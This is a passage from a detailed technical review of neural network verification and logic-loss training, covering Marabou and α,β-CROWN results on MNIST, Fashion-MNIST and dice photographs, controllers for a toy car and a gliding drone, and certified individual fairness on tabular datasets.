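Loose bounds make timeouts more likely, especially when the specification holds by only a small margin. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, measure looseness as the difference between the smallest margin found by sampling and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of that smallest margin. For the earlier network with a dip, with k = 10 and the eleven grid points as samples, this gives (1 + 8)/1 = 9. In a standard set of 90 MNIST queries,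 16 had a value of at least 200,000, and Troxell and colleagues think loose bounds were the main obstacle there. Looseness relative to the margin may also explain why QLL training reduces timeouts: a bound that is too low by 3 still proves a specification with a margin of 5, but not one with a margin of 1.

They also constructed queries for which they could prove that the network is robust, so a verifier's failure on one of them cannot be due to a real violation. One construction uses pairs of neurons such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x), with x between −1 and 1. Either neuron can be 0, but the larger of the two is always at least 0.1. A tool that bounds each neuron separately misses this connection and has to recover it by splitting the problem into cases. With ten minutes per query, Marabou proved 2 of 14 such queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 13 and PyRAT, another verifier, proved all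 14. An "unknown" result can therefore depend on the tool even when the specification holds.

Replacing Marabou might not have removed the unknowns here, though. On the 90 MNIST queries, with six minutes each, Marabou answered 38 correctly and the best of the five tools answered 47. On 30 queries about small convolutional networks, which are closer to those of Flinkow and colleagues, Marabou did best, with 20 correct answers. The test used no graphics processors, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

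The 30-second limit is short for a hard query. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition allowed 100 seconds per query for its CIFAR-100 networks, though these have millions of parameters. A longer limit would resolve some unknowns, but probably not all. In the benchmarks of *Marabou 2.0*, at least 17 queries from one family were still unanswered after an hour. Running an attack first would also help, and several tools in the competition do so. One of them, the deliberately basic SuperSimple, runs PGD and then computes bounds without case-splitting.

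Verifiers can also be wrong when they do return an answer. When Troxell and colleagues set the radius to 0.999 times the largest at which the network is robust, several verifiers reported violations that did not exist, mainly because of numerical tolerances. Such errors affect specifications that hold by a very small margin, so they are unlikely to account for much of the 32.4% refuted for DL2.

### Certifying half the training radius

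Flinkow and colleagues also verified every network at half the radius used in training. The results for three specifications are below. STL and QLL are at setting 1 for the clothing specification and setting 5 for the other two.

| Specification and data | Training | Proved, full radius | Unknown, full radius | Proved, half radius | Unknown, half radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Baseline | 19.0 | 1.8 | 54.0 | 12.4 |
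| | DL2 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 85.6 | 8.8 |
| | STL | 28.4 | 34.4 | 85.0 | 10.2 |
| | QLL | 97.4 | 2.0 | 99.6 | 0.2 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST, 0.1 | Baseline | 2.0 | 14.2 | 66.6 | 11.6 |
| | DL2 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 95.6 | 3.0 |
| | STL and QLL | 93.4 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, 0.2 | Baseline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| | DL2 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 38.6 | 12.2 |
| | QLL | 46.0 | 30.0 | 88.2 | 0.8 |

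For the clothing specification, halving the radius to ε = 0.05 raises DL2's verified rate from 31.0% to 85.6%. The study has no attack results at this radius, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 14.4 points, down from 68.8. QLL's verified rate is over 99% at every softness setting.

A smaller radius can lead to more timeouts. The baseline's unknowns rise from 1.8% to 12.4% on the clothing specification and from 0% to 13.8% on classification robustness. The 2025 baseline showed the same pattern, probably because violations are quick to find where they are common.

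These figures support training at a larger radius than the one to be certified, but less strongly than they seem to. Part of the improvement comes from checking a smaller region, since the verified rate of the baseline, which is trained without a logic loss, also rises by 35 points. At ε = 0.05, the DL2 networks still lead the baseline by 31.6 points. But as in 2025, there is no network trained at the smaller radius for comparison.

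Certified training has used the same approach for years. For MNIST, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) trains at a radius of 0.2 when certifying at 0.1, and at 0.4 when certifying at 0.3, to reduce overfitting. One of the competition's two vision transformers, which are image classifiers with a more complicated design, was also trained at twice the test radius. Its accuracy is 59.8%, while the other, trained at the test radius, reaches 62.2%. The two also differ in size and training method, so the 2.4-point difference doesn't measure the larger radius's effect on accuracy.

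A proof at a smaller ε covers smaller pixel changes. On a scale of 256 grey levels, a proof at ε = 0.05 covers changes of up to about 13 levels per pixel, compared with about 25 at ε = 0.1. The proof at 0.05 therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can change pixels by 20 levels.

QLL lowers accuracy. At the softest setting, the networks label 84.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.4% for the baseline, so they make about a quarter more mistakes. Accuracy falls by 2.1 to 2.5 points at the harder settings, and by only 0.5 points with DL2. Even under attack, only 0.6% of the images violate the specification, so nearly all of the QLL networks' mistakes are confusions within a group or with trousers and bags. One would expect this from a loss that separates shirts from sneakers but does nothing to distinguish shirts from coats.

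Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on whether the perturbations are random or chosen by an attacker. Under random noise, the baseline already satisfies the specification 99.9% of the time, so QLL training would add three mistakes per hundred images for almost no benefit. Under attack, the baseline fails on most images. DL2 is a compromise if the smaller radius is enough, with the specification proved for 85.6% of images at ε = 0.05 and accuracy reduced by half a percentage point.

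## Dice faces: violations that both attacks missed

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attacking with QLL exposed many of the violations that the DL2 and fuzzy-logic attacks had missed. On photographs of dice, the third data set in the 2026 study, Marabou found violations around many images that had survived the QLL attack as well. This is evidence that an attack needs more than a loss with a slope everywhere.

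### One die, two specifications

Flinkow and colleagues rolled dice, took 340 colour photographs and noted the three visible faces in each. The images are 28 × 28 pixels, and the network has six outputs, one for each face. They trained it on 272 of the images, randomly varying the colours, and tested it on the other 68.

Opposite faces of a die add up to seven, so the pairs are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. A camera that sees three faces sees exactly one from each pair. The label counts agree: 156 photographs show a 1 and 184 show a 6, which makes 340. The two specifications are:

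- **Not-Both**: for every x′ in B(x, 4/255) and every opposite pair, the network does not predict both faces.
- **Exactly-One**: for every x′ in B(x, 4/255) and every opposite pair, the network predicts one face and not the other.

The radius lets each colour value change by four of its 255 steps.

A network that predicts no faces at all satisfies Not-Both everywhere. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this kind of solution a constraint satisfaction shortcut and considers it a particular problem where the constraints provide most of the supervision. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposes a different kind of logic loss to avoid it. Exactly-One blocks this particular shortcut because an empty prediction violates it. (Always predicting 1, 2 and 3 would still satisfy it.)

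The dice networks also have a label for every face, and the prediction loss penalises missed faces. But accuracy is a weak check for missed faces. Some of the reported averages, such as 83.6%, cannot come from counting whole images, so the study probably counts individual labels. A network that predicts nothing would then score 50%. One that leaves out a single visible face in every photograph would always satisfy Not-Both and never Exactly-One, yet it would score five out of six, or 83.3%, about what all the networks score.

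### Exactly-One under attack and verification

The attack ran with 30 steps and 3 restarts, slightly more than on the other data sets. The percentages below are averages over five networks, with STL and QLL at setting 5. They fit counts out of 340 (five networks times 68 images), so Marabou apparently checked every test image. The attack and the verifier were therefore run on the same images, unlike in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, so the last column can give the smallest number of violations that the attack must have missed.

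| Training | Prediction accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Missed by QLL attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 88.2 | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 24.4 |
| STL | 82.9 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 85.0 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
| QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 29.1 |

For DL2, the constraint satisfaction rate measured with its own attack is 86.8 percentage points higher than the formally verified rate. Switching to the stronger QLL attack reduces the gap by 55.9 points, to 30.9. Timeouts can account for at most 6.5 of the remaining points, so at least 24.4 are real violations that the QLL attack missed. The QLL attack found no violation in 116 of the 340 cases, but Marabou refuted at least 83 of those.

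DL2's own attack found violations in 34 cases and the QLL attack in 224, which is at most 258 distinct cases. Marabou refuted 307, so the two attacks together missed violations in at least 49 cases.

The QLL networks have the most proofs, but the gap between their attack and proof results is no smaller. They pass about half of the attacks and have proofs for 14.7% of the images. The QLL attack's pass rate is 35 points above the proof rate, and at least 29.1 of those points are violations that the attack missed.

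Many of the missed violations needed only part of the permitted change. When Marabou searched half the radius, 2/255, it refuted 72.6% of the cases for DL2 and 55.9% for QLL. The QLL attack could use the full radius but found violations in only 65.9% and 50.3%, respectively.

The four fuzzy logics do not do much better than DL2. They pass 86–92% of their own attacks and 25–34% of the QLL attacks, and 3–6% of the images have proofs. Most of these percentages fit three networks rather than the stated five. Only STL and QLL have a higher verified rate than the baseline.

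### Not-Both is easier, and the attack still misses most violations

For Not-Both, the study tries STL and QLL at four settings. The table shows the one with the most proofs for each.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Missed by QLL attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | – | 56.5 | 12.4 | 82.1 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
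| DL2 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 82.1 | 4.4 | 47.1 |
| STL, setting 1 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 82.4 | 17.4 | 0.3 | 15.0 |
| QLL, setting 2 | 84.1 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 15.9 | 1.2 | 14.4 |

On the QLL networks, the QLL attack found violations in 5 of the 340 cases, a pass rate of 98.5%. Marabou found violations in 54, about one case in six, so the pass rate under attack overstates how often the networks satisfy the constraint.

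STL and QLL are practically tied, with 280 and 282 proofs. Choosing the best setting on the test images inflates both counts, but the two are still close when averaged over all four settings, at 75.3% for STL and 75.7% for QLL. DL2 is level with the baseline.

The Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline exactly in accuracy and verified rates, including the standard deviations, so their logic losses apparently never changed the weights. For Gödel, the cause is probably its negation, which maps a truth value of exactly 0 to 1 and every other value to 0, and so provides no gradient. Łukasiewicz negation does have a gradient, so the identical results of those networks are harder to explain.

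Part of the success on Not-Both may come from predicting fewer faces. The baseline networks appear to be the same in both experiments, and replacing Not-Both with Exactly-One halves their verified rate, from 12.4% to 6.2%. The rate drops more steeply for QLL at setting 5, from 69.7% to 14.7%, and for STL, from 73.5% to 10.6%. These steeper drops would be consistent with training on Not-Both mainly pushing the six outputs down, but the comparison can't confirm this because the study trained separate networks for each specification. Checking Exactly-One on the networks trained for Not-Both would show how many of their proofs depend on missing faces.

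### Why a slope may not be enough

One possible cause of the missed violations is that the specification can fail in several ways. Exactly-One can fail in six ways, because the network can predict both faces or neither for each of the three pairs. QLL's smooth "and" gives most of the gradient to the requirement closest to failing at the current input.

Suppose a photograph shows 1, 2 and 3, and the network predicts a face when its logit is above 0. The logit for "6" is −2, and no permitted change to the photograph can raise it by more than 1.5. The logit for "3" is 3, and some permitted change lowers it by 4. Only "3" can therefore be pushed past 0, but "6" starts closer to 0. With p = 5, "6" gets about 99% of the gradient divided between the two. The attack raises the logit for "6" to −0.5 and gets stuck, and restarts are likely to end the same way. Six separate attacks, one for each way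 to fail, would avoid this.

The other possible explanation is that the attack and the verifier searched different regions. In the slides for *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025), the code defines the region as x ± ε, without clipping to valid colours, and divides ε by the standard deviation of the data if the images are normalised. The verifier's query has to use the same scaling. If the verifier searched a region more than twice as wide as the attack's at the same nominal radius, it could find more violations at half the radius than the attack found at the full radius, as happened here. The QLL attack did not fall short in this way on MNIST classification robustness, so the mistake would have to be specific to the dice.

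The study reports no test that distinguishes between the two explanations, but anyone with the code could check whether Marabou's violating inputs lie inside the attack's region. Until someone does, the missed violations are strong but not conclusive evidence against the attack.

### Earlier reports of the same task

Before the five-seed averages of May 2026, the researchers had presented Not-Both results four times, apparently with one network per logic each time. The poster came first (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, 2025). Slides followed from Flinkow in October 2025, from Flinkow in January 2026 and from Flinkow and Monahan in March. "New logic" stands for QLL and its predecessors. The table gives the verified results as published:

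| Report | Radius verified | Baseline | DL2 | STL | New logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 poster | 16/255 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 49 | – | 66 of 66 |
| October 2025 | 4/255 | 10 of 63 | 22 of 51 | – | 68 of 68 |
| January 2026 | 4/255 | 25.9% | 83.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| January 2026 | 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| March 2026 | 4/255 | 20.6% | 51.5% | – | 100% |
| March 2026 | 8/255 | 0% | 16.2% | – | 100% |
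| March 2026 | 16/255 | 0% | 1.5% | – | 91.2% |
| May 2026, five seeds | 4/255 | 12.4% | 13.5% | 71.5–82.4% | 69.7–82.9% |

The poster and the October slides appear to exclude timeouts from the denominator. The poster used 69 test images, so DL2's "0 of 49" means 49 refutations and 20 unknowns. In the October slides, DL2's 22 proofs are 43.1% of the answered queries but 32.4% of all 68 images. The March percentages use all 68 images.

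At 4/255, DL2 goes from 32.4% to 83.8%, then to 51.5% and finally to 13.5%. The May figures rule out the random seed as the whole explanation for these changes. Five networks with an average of 13.5% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points cannot include one above about 46%, so the January and March networks were better than every DL2 network in the May study.

The most likely reason is the training radius. In October, the baseline passed the attack on 4.4% of the images but had proofs for 14.7%. The attack and the proofs can't have used the same radius, because an image with a proof passes every attack at that radius. The attack must have used a larger radius than 4/255, presumably the 16/255 used to train the poster's networks. If the networks in the slides were also trained at 16/255, the proofs at 4/255 cover only a quarter of their training radius. In May, training and verification both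 used 4/255.

The baseline is a rough control because it has no training radius. Its earlier results at 4/255 ranged from 14.7% to 25.9%, all within about one standard deviation of the May average.

Unlike the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the dice reports allow a comparison between networks trained at the certified radius and networks trained at a larger one. The larger radius seems to help a great deal. It also seems to reduce accuracy, since the new logic was 3 to 8 points below the baseline in the slides but within about a point of it in May. Eight points correspond to half a wrong label per photograph, which again could mean missing faces.

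Other changes confound the comparison. The poster describes plain PGD and a weighted sum of the two losses. By October, Flinkow's framework offered AutoPGD and GradNorm, and by May both the loss balancing and the new logic had changed again.

### What 68 photographs can settle

Each test image accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. At 95% confidence, 66 proofs in 66 answered queries mean the specification could still fail in the region around up to 4.4% of new photographs, while 0 proofs in 49 mean it could hold in the region around up to 5.9%. Random variation in which photographs were chosen cannot explain a difference that large.

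Testing one network per logic can't show whether another training run would give the same result, however many images the verifier checks. At 16/255, the contrast between DL2 and the new logic appeared in three reports with different results, so it probably doesn't depend on one lucky run. STL's 1.8% at that radius comes from a single network with 11 timeouts. At 4/255, with five networks each, STL and QLL are tied on Not-Both.

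Five seeds are still few for measuring small differences. On Exactly-One, QLL has 50 proofs to STL's 36, a lead of about three images per network, with standard deviations of 10.3 and 9.1 points. This lead is less than one standard error, so the study's claim of a substantial lead is doubtful on this constraint too. QLL's 11.5-point lead over DL2 is about 2.4 standard errors and more likely to be real. The small sample matters less for the missed violations, because each refutation concerns a particular image and network. Testing more photographs would change the measured rate of missed violations but would not invalidate those already found.

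## Road-following and drone controllers: attack results without useful proofs

The networks discussed so far all classify images. A controller outputs a number that steers a machine, and the rule it must obey limits that number. Researchers have used logic losses to train controllers for a toy car and a gliding drone. In both cases, tests suggest that the training worked, but verifiers have proved almost nothing of practical use. The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues covers only images, so there are no QLL results to compare with these.

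### A toy car on a Lego road

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a track from Lego road plates for a small robot car with a camera. A network with 234,136 parameters predicts the x and y coordinates of the centre of the path from each camera image, and these coordinates determine the motor commands. The researchers collected 385 images, shrank them to 112 × 112 pixels and converted them to greyscale.

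The specification is standard robustness:

for every x′ in B(x, ε), both coordinates of f(x′) are within δ of those of f(x).

One network learned from the labels alone, and the other also had a Gödel logic loss for this formula.

Bukhari and colleagues report that the logic loss drastically improved constraint accuracy, but they show this only in a plot with a scale from 70% to 100%. They don't say whether the tested inputs were random or came from an attack. If they came from an attack, it may have been weak because, as on MNIST, the formula always holds at the original image and the fuzzy loss is probably flat there.

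### Verifiers that could not process the network

The researchers tried several verifiers, most of them through DNNV, a common interface for such tools:

| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Unsuitable for regression without modification |
| Marabou | Installation within DNNV failed |
| BaB | Error after 0.35 seconds: unsupported computation graph |
| Reluplex | Error after 0.36 seconds: unsupported computation graph |
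| nnenum | Unspecified error after 0.75 seconds |
| ERAN | "Unknown" after 4.97 seconds |
| NNV | Output bounds, but no verdict |

Only the last two rows contain information about the specification. Unlike a timeout, an error message does not even indicate that the query was hard for the tool.

Bukhari and colleagues blame the unsupported graphs on max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and tanh layers, which squeeze the final outputs into the range from −1 to 1. Many verifiers accept only ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, and tanh has no linear pieces.

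An engineer can rewrite both layers. The larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so three ReLUs can replace the maximum of four values. Tanh is strictly increasing, so an output stays within δ of its original value exactly when the input to tanh stays between two fixed numbers. The engineer can compute those numbers beforehand, remove the tanh layer and verify that its input stays between them.

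The network would still be large for a complete verifier. It has about 16,000 ReLUs, and rewriting the pooling layers would add almost 12,000 more. The Fashion-MNIST networks, with roughly 700 ReLUs in their first layer, already caused many timeouts.

ERAN could process the network, but the query was very demanding. The slides by Bukhari and colleagues show ε = 48/255, or about 0.19, and δ = 0.1. An input change of size ε might well move the predicted point by more than δ, in which case no proof exists.

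### Bounds that cover nearly the whole image

With NNV, a verification toolbox for Matlab, the researchers used much smaller perturbations and computed bounds on the predicted coordinates, in pixels, for one image:

| ε | Training | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Labels only | 9–107 | 19–97 |
| 0.001 | With Gödel loss | 8–107 | 15–97 |
| 0.01 | Labels only | 1–112 | 1–112 |
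| 0.01 | With Gödel loss | 1–112 | 1–112 |

If the network's scale from −1 to 1 maps evenly onto the 112 pixels, δ = 0.1 is 5.6 pixels. A proof would therefore need a range at most about 11 pixels wide, centred on the original prediction. The ranges for x are 98 and 99 pixels wide even at the smaller perturbation, so they don't prove the specification.

They don't disprove it either, because they are only outer bounds. The range always includes the original prediction, which satisfies the specification, so no outer bound can disprove standard robustness.

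We also can't tell from the bounds whether the logic loss helped. The width of each range is the output's true movement plus the tool's overestimate, and nobody measured the two separately. The true x-coordinate might move by 60 pixels in the first network and by 3 in the second, or the other way round, so the slightly wider ranges after Gödel training aren't evidence that it did harm. At ε = 0.01 the ranges fill the whole image, which would hide any difference between the networks.

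Bukhari and colleagues take the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to input changes, but the ranges could also be wide because the computed bounds are loose. They attribute the function that computed the bounds to NNV, although Matlab's own library has a function of the same name. MathWorks warns in its manual page, *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, that the bounds "may not be tight".

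A rough calculation shows how the overestimate can grow. Interval arithmetic, used earlier on a three-neuron example, multiplies the width of the ranges at each layer by the sum of a neuron's absolute weights. With typical starting weights, that sum is about √n/2 for a neuron with n inputs. The two convolutional layers have 9 inputs per neuron, and the three later layers have 784, 256 and 128, so together they multiply the width by about 1,400. At ε = 0.001 each pixel's range is 0.002 wide, so the range before tanh could be 2.9 wide, enough for the output range to cover most of the scale from −1 to 1. The true movement may be far smaller. The Matlab function uses a tighter method, which MathWorks describes as exact for some layers and approximate for others, but trained weights are often larger than starting ones, which would widen the range.

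Some of the software obstacles have since shrunk. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* now lists max-pooling among the layers that NNV accepts. In 2026 MathWorks added options for tighter bounds, including α,β-CROWN, with an example that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, an image regression task like road-following. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using α,β-CROWN for controllers.

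### A gliding drone under attack

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow the line y = −x, descending one metre for every metre forward. Its network has six inputs, far fewer than the road-following network: two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change, and the position (x, y). The output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, with higher values pitching the drone down.

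The four specifications are:

- **Far above the line:** if the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, so the drone pitches down.
- **Close to the line:** if the drone is within 2 metres of the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
- **Diving fast:** if the drone is at most 2 metres above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, so the drone pitches up.
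- **Smoothness:** close to the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

The researchers trained a separate network for each specification and logic, and attacked each one using PGD with 50 steps and 80 restarts. The last column compares the typical error of the DL2 network's predictions with the baseline's.

| Specification | Baseline, random pass rate | Baseline, attack pass rate | DL2, attack pass rate | Fuzzy logics, attack pass rate | DL2 error relative to baseline |
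|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line | 96.88% | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 1.8 times |
| Close to the line | 23.44% | 0% | 95.31% | 82.81–85.94% | 2.9 times |
| Diving fast | 0% | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 3.4 times |
| Smoothness | 57.81% | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 5.1 times |

All the pass rates are multiples of 1/64, so the test set probably has 64 points, and 98.44% would mean that the attack found a violation for one of them. The DL2 network trained for smoothness has a typical error of 15% of the output range, compared with 3% for the baseline.

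Flinkow and colleagues ran no verifier in this paper, so the figures are only upper bounds on how often the specifications hold. After training with a logic loss, every random input satisfied its specification. The DL2 and fuzzy-logic losses are flat at such inputs, so most of the attack's 80 restarts probably began without a useful gradient. On MNIST, a DL2 network that withstood every attack of this kind was proved to satisfy its specification on only 14.6% of the images.

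Another problem is that the software searches boxes, in which every input has a fixed lower and upper limit, but whether the drone is above the line depends on x and y together. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that boxes cannot express this condition, so they replace the drone's own x with the x of the test point. Taken literally, this means that for a test point at x = 20, every state with y ≥ −18 counts as far above the line. The specification would therefore require a drone at x = 1 and y = −10 to pitch down, even though it is 9 metres below the line.

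### What Marabou proved about the drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues used Vehicle and Marabou to verify controllers for the same drone. Marabou accepts conditions that link several inputs, so it could check the original rule for being above the line. Each query covered the whole range of the training data rather than the area around one data point.

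The researchers looked for the smallest distance y\* at which Marabou could prove the rule. A proof at y\* = 5 would mean that the controller always pitches the drone down when it is at least 5 metres above the line. They trained the logic-loss networks for y\* = 2. "Adversarial" in the table means training on PGD attacks against smoothness, without a differentiable logic.

| Rule | Baseline | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
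|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line, pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Far below the line, pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Several of these proofs seem to be empty. Flinkow and colleagues list input ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 for x and −41.68 to 4.20 for y, so the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. The values in the table, 46 and 42, are the first whole numbers beyond those limits. At these distances the region contains no states, so any network satisfies the rule. For the rule about being below the line, none of the four training methods produced a proof that covers a state within these ranges.

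The other three proofs are valid but cover few states. States at least 2 metres above the line make up about half of the rectangle of possible positions. The DL2 proof covers 13% of those states and the Gödel proof 19%, and all the covered states are far from the path the drone should follow. Kessler and colleagues themselves call the region around the line "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

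DL2 does no better here than adversarial training without a logic, and Gödel does only slightly better. This comparison is uncertain because the networks differed in structure and the researchers had unresolved problems with Marabou. They also don't say whether the proofs at smaller distances failed because of violations or because Marabou returned no result, so the true thresholds could be lower than those in the table.

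The rule for staying close to the line failed at every distance. The rule for diving fast succeeded at every distance, even for the baseline, which is surprising because Flinkow and colleagues' baseline violated their version of the rule at every random input. Kessler and colleagues' results also conflict with each other. A proof shows that the adversarially trained network's output is at least 0.187 from 30 metres above the line. If the diving rule also held that far up, the output would have to be exactly 0.187 for every fast-diving state there. More likely, the tested distances stopped short of 30 metres, or one of the queries contained a mistake.

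Kessler and colleagues also verified local robustness around the training points, but only for the baseline and the adversarially trained network. With inputs scaled to the range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 and an allowed output change of 0.01, Marabou proved the property at 17.0% of the points for the baseline and 23.9% for the adversarially trained network. Many entries in the published table are 100%, but all of them are for allowed output changes of 1 or more, and a change of 1 is the output's entire range if the researchers scaled it like the inputs.

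### Following the drone through time

Kessler and colleagues also used CORA, a tool that encloses all the positions the drone can reach, because a proof about the controller's output doesn't show where the drone will fly. They checked whether the drone would be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. CORA confirmed this for the adversarially trained network but not for the baseline. Its enclosures can include positions the drone can't reach, so the baseline result doesn't prove that the drone would be more than 2 metres away. They did not report a CORA result for the logic-trained networks.

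The proof covers starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29 metres, with the other five starting values fixed. When several starting values varied, the enclosures grew uncontrollably. Even with only the height varying, the researchers had to simplify the flight equations and split the height range into smaller parts, and some computations took more than eight hours.

### Few inputs, but large regions

A verifier can split a six-dimensional input region into small boxes and check each one, but this is infeasible for an MNIST image. Kessler and colleagues' own networks are also tiny, with 11 ReLU neurons each and therefore at most 2,048 combinations of active and inactive neurons.

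Regions are harder to choose for the drone than for images. With an image, a researcher can reduce ε until the proofs succeed, and each proof still covers the immediate surroundings of a real picture. The drone's physical ranges are fixed. Raising y\* also makes the rule easier to prove, but it first removes the states near the line, where a well-controlled drone will be most of the time.

A proof over a physical range applies to every state in that range, including states missing from the data. But a single violation anywhere makes the proof fail, so the result for each rule is a yes or a no instead of a percentage of test points. Splitting the region would be more informative, because the verifier could report what share of the volume it proved and where the violations are.

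The drone's attack results and proofs can't be used to measure the gap between attack-tested and verified constraint satisfaction, because they come from different networks and different regions. Flinkow and colleagues' networks have hidden layers of only 64 and 32 neurons, and their first three specifications use boxes and simple limits on the output, which Marabou can handle. Checking 64 test points would take 64 queries per network, or 128 for the rule with both an upper and a lower limit.

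## Fair representations: DL2 training followed by exact certification

An earlier use of DL2 led to proofs for most of its test cases, whereas verifiers proved little about the toy car and the drone. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) trained networks to treat similar people alike, then ran an exact check for each person in the test set. The data are tables about people or communities, such as census and credit records, and most of these datasets have far fewer inputs than an image.

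### Fairness as a specification

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. A regulator defines "similar" with a formula φ(x, x′). For example, x′ might count as similar to x if all categories except race are the same and every numerical attribute differs by at most α. If S(x) is the set of everyone similar to x, the specification is

for every x′ in S(x), M(x′) = M(x),

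where M(x) is the model's decision about x. S(x) takes the place of the region B(x, ε).

Ruoss and colleagues split the model into an encoder f, which turns a person's record into a representation of 20 numbers, and a classifier, which makes the decision from those numbers. One organisation can then train the encoder, and others can build classifiers on it without knowing the similarity rule. The encoder's own specification is that if φ(x, x′) holds, then f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ in every coordinate.

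DL2 turns this implication into a product of two losses, one for "not φ" and one for the distance condition. The search for violations stays inside S(x), where φ holds, so the distance loss, max(d − δ, 0), measures the violation.

The search for an x′ that violates the rule runs 25 steps of PGD on the negated formula, whose loss is essentially max(δ − d, 0). This loss has a nonzero gradient where the rule holds, unlike the flat losses that gave the attacks on MNIST no gradient to follow. It becomes flat once d exceeds δ, so after finding a violation, the search has no gradient toward the worst one.

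PGD moves in small steps, but categorical features have no values between categories. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let the search mix categories in fractions that add up to 1, such as 0.7 of one race and 0.3 of another. As a result, training also covers inputs that cannot describe a real person, while the later certification considers only whole categories.

### Computing the largest distance

The check uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input a between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output v satisfies

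v ≥ 0, v ≥ a, v ≤ u·i, v ≤ a − l·(1 − i),

where i is 0 or 1. Setting i = 1 forces v = a, and i = 0 forces v = 0, so the constraints describe the neuron exactly. Each category becomes a group of 0-or-1 variables that add up to 1, and each numerical attribute becomes a variable with an upper and a lower limit.

The solver then maximises the change in each of the 20 coordinates over everyone in S(x). The largest of the 20 results, r, is the radius of a box around f(x) that contains the representations of all similar people. PGD gives only a lower bound on this distance, but r is the true maximum.

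In the second step, the classifier's owner receives f(x) and r and checks whether every point in the box gets the same decision. If so, everyone in S(x) does too. Ruoss and colleagues use a second MILP for this check. Their main experiments use logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 20 numbers. Within the box, the score changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights, so a simple formula would also work.

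Each step is exact, but the combined procedure is an incomplete verifier. Like interval arithmetic, the box ignores how the coordinates vary together, so it can contain a point that matches no similar person and gets a different decision. The check then fails even if everyone in S(x) gets the same decision, so a person without a certificate counts as unknown, not refuted. A single MILP for the encoder and classifier together would remove this weakness, but the classifier's owner would then need the similarity rule and the original record.

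### Certified rates on six data sets

The models predict income (Adult), reoffending (Compas), a community's level of violent crime (Crime), credit risk (German), mortality (Health) and success in the bar exam (Law School). Ruoss and colleagues tried five similarity rules:

- **Noise:** numerical attributes may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age in Adult.
- **Category:** only certain categories may differ. These are gender in Adult and German, race in Compas, state in Crime, gender and age in Health, and race and gender in Law School.
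- **Category + noise:** both kinds of difference are allowed.
- **Conditional:** the tolerance is 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, depending on whether both people are below or above a threshold, such as the median age.
- **Rank:** two law students from different racial groups are similar if their grade ranks within their groups are close.

"Ordinary" in the table means training with the weight of the fairness loss set to zero. All figures are percentages of the test set.

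| Rule | Data | Certified, ordinary | Certified, DL2 | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adult | 59.0 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| Noise | Compas | 32.1 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Noise | Crime | 7.4 | 66.9 | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Noise | German | 71.0 | 97.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Noise | Health | 75.4 | 97.8 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Noise | Law School | 57.9 | 69.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
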